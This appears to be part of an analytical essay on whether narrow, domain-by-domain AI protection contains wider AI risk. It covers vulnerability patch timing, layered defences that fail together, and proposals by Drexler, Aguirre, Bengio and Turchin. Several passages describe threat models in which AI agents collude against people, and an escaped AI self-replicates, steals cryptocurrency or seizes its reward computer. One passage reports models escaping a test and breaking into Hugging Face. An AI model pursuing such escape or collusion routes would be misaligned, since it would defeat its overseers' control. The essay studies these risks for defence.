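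An open model with this much skill doesn't necessarily lead to a wave of attacks. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that, by 6 October, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The observation counts against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. Defenders can use GLM-5.3 too, including those who don't qualify for verified access elsewhere.

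The value of a delay depends on how much defenders can finish before it ends. Suppose defenders get a restricted model first, and attackers can find the same flaws once an open model catches up. A flaw found on the first day might take the full 90 days to patch, and users might take another 43 days to install the patch. The total, 133 days, is longer than a four-month lead. The table shows how many days of searching would produce fixes that reach users in time.

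| Time to patch and install | Four-month lead (122 days) | Seven-month lead (213 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 + 43 days | None | 80 days |
| 90 + 7 days | 25 days | 116 days |
| 30 + 43 days | 49 days | 140 days |
| 30 + 7 days | 85 days | 176 days |

This model is rough, because some states may already have comparable tools and many flaws will go unexploited even after the lead ends. It also covers only flaws that a patch can fix, so a lead of a few months would help much less with the withheld weaknesses in encryption.

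For ordinary software, extending the lead from four months to seven saves 91 days, and moving from the slowest repairs in the table to the fastest saves 96. Faster repair also doesn't require withholding a useful tool from legitimate defenders.

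## Does protecting one domain at a time contain the wider risk?

Faster patching helps with software flaws, but software is only one domain, or bounded field of activity, in which AI could do harm. Some people who work on AI safety hope to make the whole world safer in the same piecemeal way, by keeping AI systems narrow and protecting one domain after another. Their argument has three premises:

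1. A narrow system knows too little about the rest of the world to escape human control.
2. People can test and protect each domain separately.
3. Enough protected domains add up to a safe whole.

The argument also depends on developers continuing to build narrow systems when they could build general ones. Some supporters expect the advantages of narrow systems to be enough incentive, while others want laws to require this choice.

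### Five versions of the hope

The most detailed version comes from Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler expected AI to grow as a collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a chip. He was arguing against the common picture of a single AI agent that improves itself until nobody can control it. One service would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do everything people expect of a general AI without any single system having to do it all. Engineers could test each service separately, and a service with only one job would have no wider aim to hide from them.

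Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A system with only one of these is fairly easy to manage, and a system with two takes a lot of work to manage. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person, is very capable but narrow. Aguirre would prohibit systems that combine all three and build "Tool AI" instead, including large systems assembled from parts in ways people can follow.

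In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, and his co-authors say that narrow systems that pursue goals, such as self-driving cars, "might be operated safely" if their limits make the risk of losing control small enough. Their main proposal is an AI that explains and predicts but has no goals.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, called for defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. This means developing protective technologies faster than those that help attackers. He included defences against disease and false information as well as secure software. If every domain were hard to attack, it would matter less who had a powerful AI.

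In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin assumes that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent AI safe, and asks whether narrow AI could stop people from building one. He describes a worldwide surveillance system, the "AI Police", that would look for forbidden research. He does not recommend the plan, but thinks it could be the only chance of preventing a hostile superintelligence.

### How much does a narrow system know?

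Bengio and colleagues make the clearest case for the first premise. Programs that predict protein structures, play chess or find cancer in medical images can beat people at those jobs, but they are unlikely to know enough about anything else to escape control. The same is surely true of a spam filter.

Harder tasks tend to need more knowledge. Aguirre points out that driving is nominally a narrow task, but a car needs extensive knowledge of the real world to drive reliably enough. Drexler's example is translation. A good translator has to know about sport, chemistry and human motives, and engineers train translation systems on text about everything. He thinks this broad knowledge is safe because the system still only turns one text into another. His services can therefore know about many subjects as long as their tasks are narrow. Bengio and colleagues' argument, by contrast, depends on limits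 to what the system knows.

Bengio and colleagues say a narrow AI would be reassuring if its makers chose a domain that gave it no expertise useful for escaping, such as skill in persuasion or hacking. A tool that finds flaws and writes exploits is designed to hack, so the usual reason for trusting a narrow system wouldn't apply to it, although it might still lack any goal or the ability to plan for long.

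Drexler also listed computer hacking and computer security as services that engineers could develop as largely separate systems. However, the same models now find flaws, exploit them and write the patches. Microsoft's MDASH does give its agents separate roles, much as Drexler would have expected, but a few language models fill most of those roles, so the agents' abilities are not separate. Drexler wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe general agents.

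### What testing the parts leaves out

System safety is a branch of engineering that studies whole systems, including the people who run them and the rules they follow. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, uses it to argue that a system can be unsafe even when its parts are reliable. A facial recognition system can work perfectly and still do great harm when a government uses it to persecute people. A system can also be safe with an unreliable part. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but aircraft fly safely because crews get new measurements and know how to react.

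The problem with the device meant to inspect Equifax's traffic was that nobody had renewed its certificate. A laboratory test would probably have found nothing wrong with the device itself.

Testing every combination of parts quickly becomes impossible as a system grows. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Engineers normally avoid this problem by letting parts interact only through a few fixed channels, and Drexler's services would work this way. This is harder with agents that choose their own tools and searches as they go, because nobody can list the interactions in advance.

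Dobbe still recommends simpler models for many safety-critical uses, because engineers can understand them well enough to design the rest of the system around them. This seems right, so a narrow tool can be worth using even if combining many of them does not contain the wider risk.

Separate AI systems might also work together in ways nobody intended. Bengio and colleagues warn that if two AI agents can each reach their goals more easily by cooperating at people's expense, cooperation is the rational choice for both. An agent good at hacking and one good at persuasion could each supply the skill the other lacked. The warning doesn't apply to a spam filter and a malware classifier, since neither pursues goals in the world.

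Drexler replies that collusion is fragile and easy for designers to disrupt. He suggests having several different systems propose answers and several others criticise them, so that a single honest critic can expose a deception. Each system would receive only the information its task required. Designers would also use fixed copies that retain nothing from one problem to the next, which would stop the systems from learning to cooperate with each other over time.

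This looks like a good design for systems that answer questions. It suits agents less well, because an agent investigating an intrusion has to retain its findings and often share them. The design also depends on the systems being really different. Many products now run on the same few models, and Bengio and colleagues think copies of the same AI may naturally collude because they share the same goals.

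### Attackers choose the route

An attacker needs only one way in, so defenders have to protect them all. Suppose a criminal could steal a company's money by exploiting a software flaw for $20,000, stealing an employee's password for $5,000, or deceiving someone by phone for $3,000. Making the software ten times as expensive to attack would leave the cheapest attack at $3,000, because the criminal would already be using the phone. Making the phone fraud ten times as expensive would raise the cheapest attack only to $5,000, because the criminal would switch to stealing a password. Criminologists call this kind of switch "displacement."

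Real attackers do seem to look for the easy route, and they often choose flaws that already have a patch.

In May 2026, Anthropic described an attempted fraud that crossed several domains. An attacker took over a bank customer's email account, made phone calls under a faked identity, and tried to get the bank to wire $1.5 million. An email filter might not have flagged the messages, because the account was genuine, and a program that checked only payments might have treated the transfer as a normal customer request. The bank detected and stopped the fraud with help from Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model.

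The case illustrates why separate tools for email, telephone calls and payments could each miss an attack that used all three. But it is a single success reported by Anthropic, which sells the model. Anthropic did not say what the model noticed, or whether the bank's other checks would have caught the fraud. The case is also not evidence of displacement, because there is no sign that the attacker chose email and telephone calls because something else was well protected.

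Supporters of domain-by-domain protection can reasonably answer that defences should go where the routes meet. Every route in this example ends in a payment. If the bank rings the customer on a number it already holds before sending a large sum, the stolen email account and the faked calls both become much less useful. Displacement is also rarely complete. A criminal who has to pay $5,000 instead of $3,000 will attack fewer companies, and some criminals won't have the skill to switch.

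### Layers that fail together

The usual answer to imperfect protection is to add more of it. If three independent defences each miss 10% of attacks, the share that gets past all of them is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

But defences can share a weakness, for example if they are detectors trained on the same data. If that weakness lets 5% of attacks past all three defences, at least 50 times as many attacks get through as would if the defences failed independently. The table assumes that each defence still misses 10% of attacks in total.

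| Number of defences | Attacks that get through if failures are independent | Attacks that get through if 5% defeat every defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% |

With the shared weakness, each defence after the second adds almost no protection. Reducing the shared failures from 5% to 1% would help far more than adding two more defences, because only about 1.1% of attacks would then get past three defences.

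Protected domains can also share a weakness, and it may be in the protection itself. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its program for detecting intruders. The update changed only the content that defines the behaviour Falcon looks for, but it made the program read memory it shouldn't have. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Airlines, hospitals and banks had to stop work, although many had no connection beyond the software they used. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand.

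An ordinary programming error caused the outage, not an attacker or a mistake by a machine learning model, so the outage is weak evidence of how often AI will fail. But somebody checking the hospitals and airlines one at a time would probably have counted Falcon as a strength in each of them. CrowdStrike later said it would release such updates in stages, a simple way to keep one mistake from reaching everybody at once.

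Encryption is an even more widely shared dependency. The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding concern methods that banks, hospitals and software companies all use, so no single industry can fix the problem for itself. General-purpose models could become another shared dependency. If a company builds separate products for email, payments and code on one model, an attack that works against the model in one product may work in the others.

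### Will developers stop at narrow systems?

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that competition puts limited AI systems at a disadvantage. A tool AI only gives people information, while an agent AI acts on its own. Gwern expects agents to be more intelligent and efficient than tools and worth more money, partly because they can learn how to learn.

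Alert triage illustrates the efficiency argument. At the speed AIDA reached in its test, an agent would need about three and a half hours to work through 1,000 alerts one at a time. Having a person spend one minute approving each decision would add nearly 17 hours.

Generality is attractive for a similar reason. Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems learn much better when trained on many kinds of task, because ideas from one subject help with another. A company that keeps its model narrow may therefore get a worse product even for the narrow job. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are trying to build agents because customers want them. It also argues that engineers can't simply decide to make a docile tool, because AI systems tend to become more driven as training makes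 them more effective.

Evidence from computer security partly supports this. Small trained models are still the better choice for spam and network traffic, but defenders increasingly use general agents to find flaws and test networks. Competition therefore seems to favour general agents most in the work where an uncontrolled agent could do the most damage.

Drexler disagrees that competition leads to general agents with open-ended goals. He argues that customers want services, and that engineers who optimise a system for one task leave it "no spare time to daydream about world domination". He also distinguishes carrying out a plan, which competition may force companies to automate for speed, from choosing the plan. A leader can take an AI's advice on strategy and still make the decision without losing much time. This is a good argument that companies don't need to give up control, but it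 doesn't show that none of them will. Drexler thought that people would probably build general agents "unless actively prevented".

Aguirre would prevent it by law, with a limit of 10²⁷ calculations on the total computing behind any AI model's output and a limit of 10²⁰ calculations a second on running a model. A company would be liable for harm from systems that combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence, even if nobody could prove the company had been careless. It could escape this strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive. Governments could enforce the computing limits through the few companies that make the specialised chips.

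Limiting computing power is a more convincing answer to competition than hoping the market will prefer narrow systems. But Aguirre accepts that the limits will become harder to maintain as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, and that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily turn into an autonomous one. Limits on computing also don't make a model narrow, since a small model can still be general.

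If the computing power needed for dangerous AI kept falling, governments would have to monitor more and more people to enforce a ban. In Turchin's plan, an extreme form of such enforcement, a nuclear power would use narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over every other country, take over the world, and install monitoring in every research centre that could do forbidden work. Turchin says this could be dangerous and immoral. The country might misjudge its advantage, which he expects to last no more than a year, and start a world war. If it succeeded, it might become a totalitarian state, or corrupt officials might use the system for themselves. The system could also fail to monitor its own centre.

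False alarms would be another problem, because each one could lead to a police investigation. Suppose the AI Police monitored a million researchers, of whom 100 were doing forbidden work, and wrongly flagged 1% of the innocent ones. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people and at most 100 guilty ones.

The plan also undermines the argument it belongs to, because if narrow AI could help one country conquer the world, keeping AI narrow does not make it safe.

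Buterin prefers decentralised defences partly because he fears this kind of central control. But in a January 2025 follow-up essay, he accepted that defence might not be enough if superintelligence arrived soon. He discussed giving governments a way to cut the world's available computing by 90–99% for a year or two, to gain time.

### Failures that nobody can undo

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) compares failures of narrow AI to ordinary break-ins, from which the victim can usually recover. It argues that a superintelligent system is different because a single failure might leave nobody able to recover. Security teams try to reduce the number of successful attacks, but the safety measures around such a system would have to work every time.

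A barrier has to be much more reliable if its first failure would be permanent. A bank can plan for a barrier that fails once in 1,000 attempts on average, which has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 attempts. But if the first failure were permanent, cutting that chance to 1% would take a barrier that fails no more than about once in 100,000 attempts. If a shared weakness let 5% of attempts through, a failure would be more likely than not within 14 attempts. Bengio and colleagues note that aviation keeps catastrophic failures below one per billion flight hours, and that nobody can yet measure the risks of AI nearly as precisely.

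The contrast is less sharp in practice. Equifax could repair its systems but couldn't make the stolen records secret again, and an attack on a hospital can kill people. Not every failure of a powerful AI is permanent, either. When OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, people found out and could respond.

Drexler expects many failures of that kind. If AI improves gradually and in many separate services, people will see harmful behaviour while it is still limited and learn from it. That would be an advantage over a single system that became dangerous all at once. The advantage depends on later failures resembling earlier ones, and on people having time to act on what they learn.

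### What a protected domain keeps out

Domain-by-domain protection works best against human attackers, who have limited money and patience and are rarely experts in several fields. Each additional obstacle deters some of them, and strong barriers between systems can keep a break-in from spreading. Defenders can also be much better off even if some attacks get through.

The same work would also hinder a general AI that escaped control. Bengio and colleagues describe how such a system could use hacking skills to copy itself across the internet so that nobody could easily turn it off, steal cryptocurrency to pay for help, or take over the computer that supplies its rewards. Secure software would obstruct all three. Aguirre wants a national programme that uses AI to rewrite existing software so that people can verify its security.

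Securing computer networks would leave other routes of attack open. In a government or company with a strong hierarchy, an AI that persuaded the person at the top could influence everyone below, and no network defence would stop it. Biological attacks are a worse problem because defenders respond slowly. Even if a friendly AI designed a vaccine at once, trials and manufacturing could take months or years while an epidemic spread. A general AI could choose among these routes and combine them without recruiting a specialist for each.

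Defenders may also have given the AI access themselves. An agent that triages alerts can read a company's logs, and a scanner can read its source code. An AI that misused this access would be as hard to spot as an intruder with a stolen password, so Bengio and colleagues want a second AI to check what an agent proposes to do. This guard must be at least as capable as the agent, a standard a narrow detector would not meet. Their proposed guard has broad knowledge of the world, and they rely on its lack of goals to make it safe.
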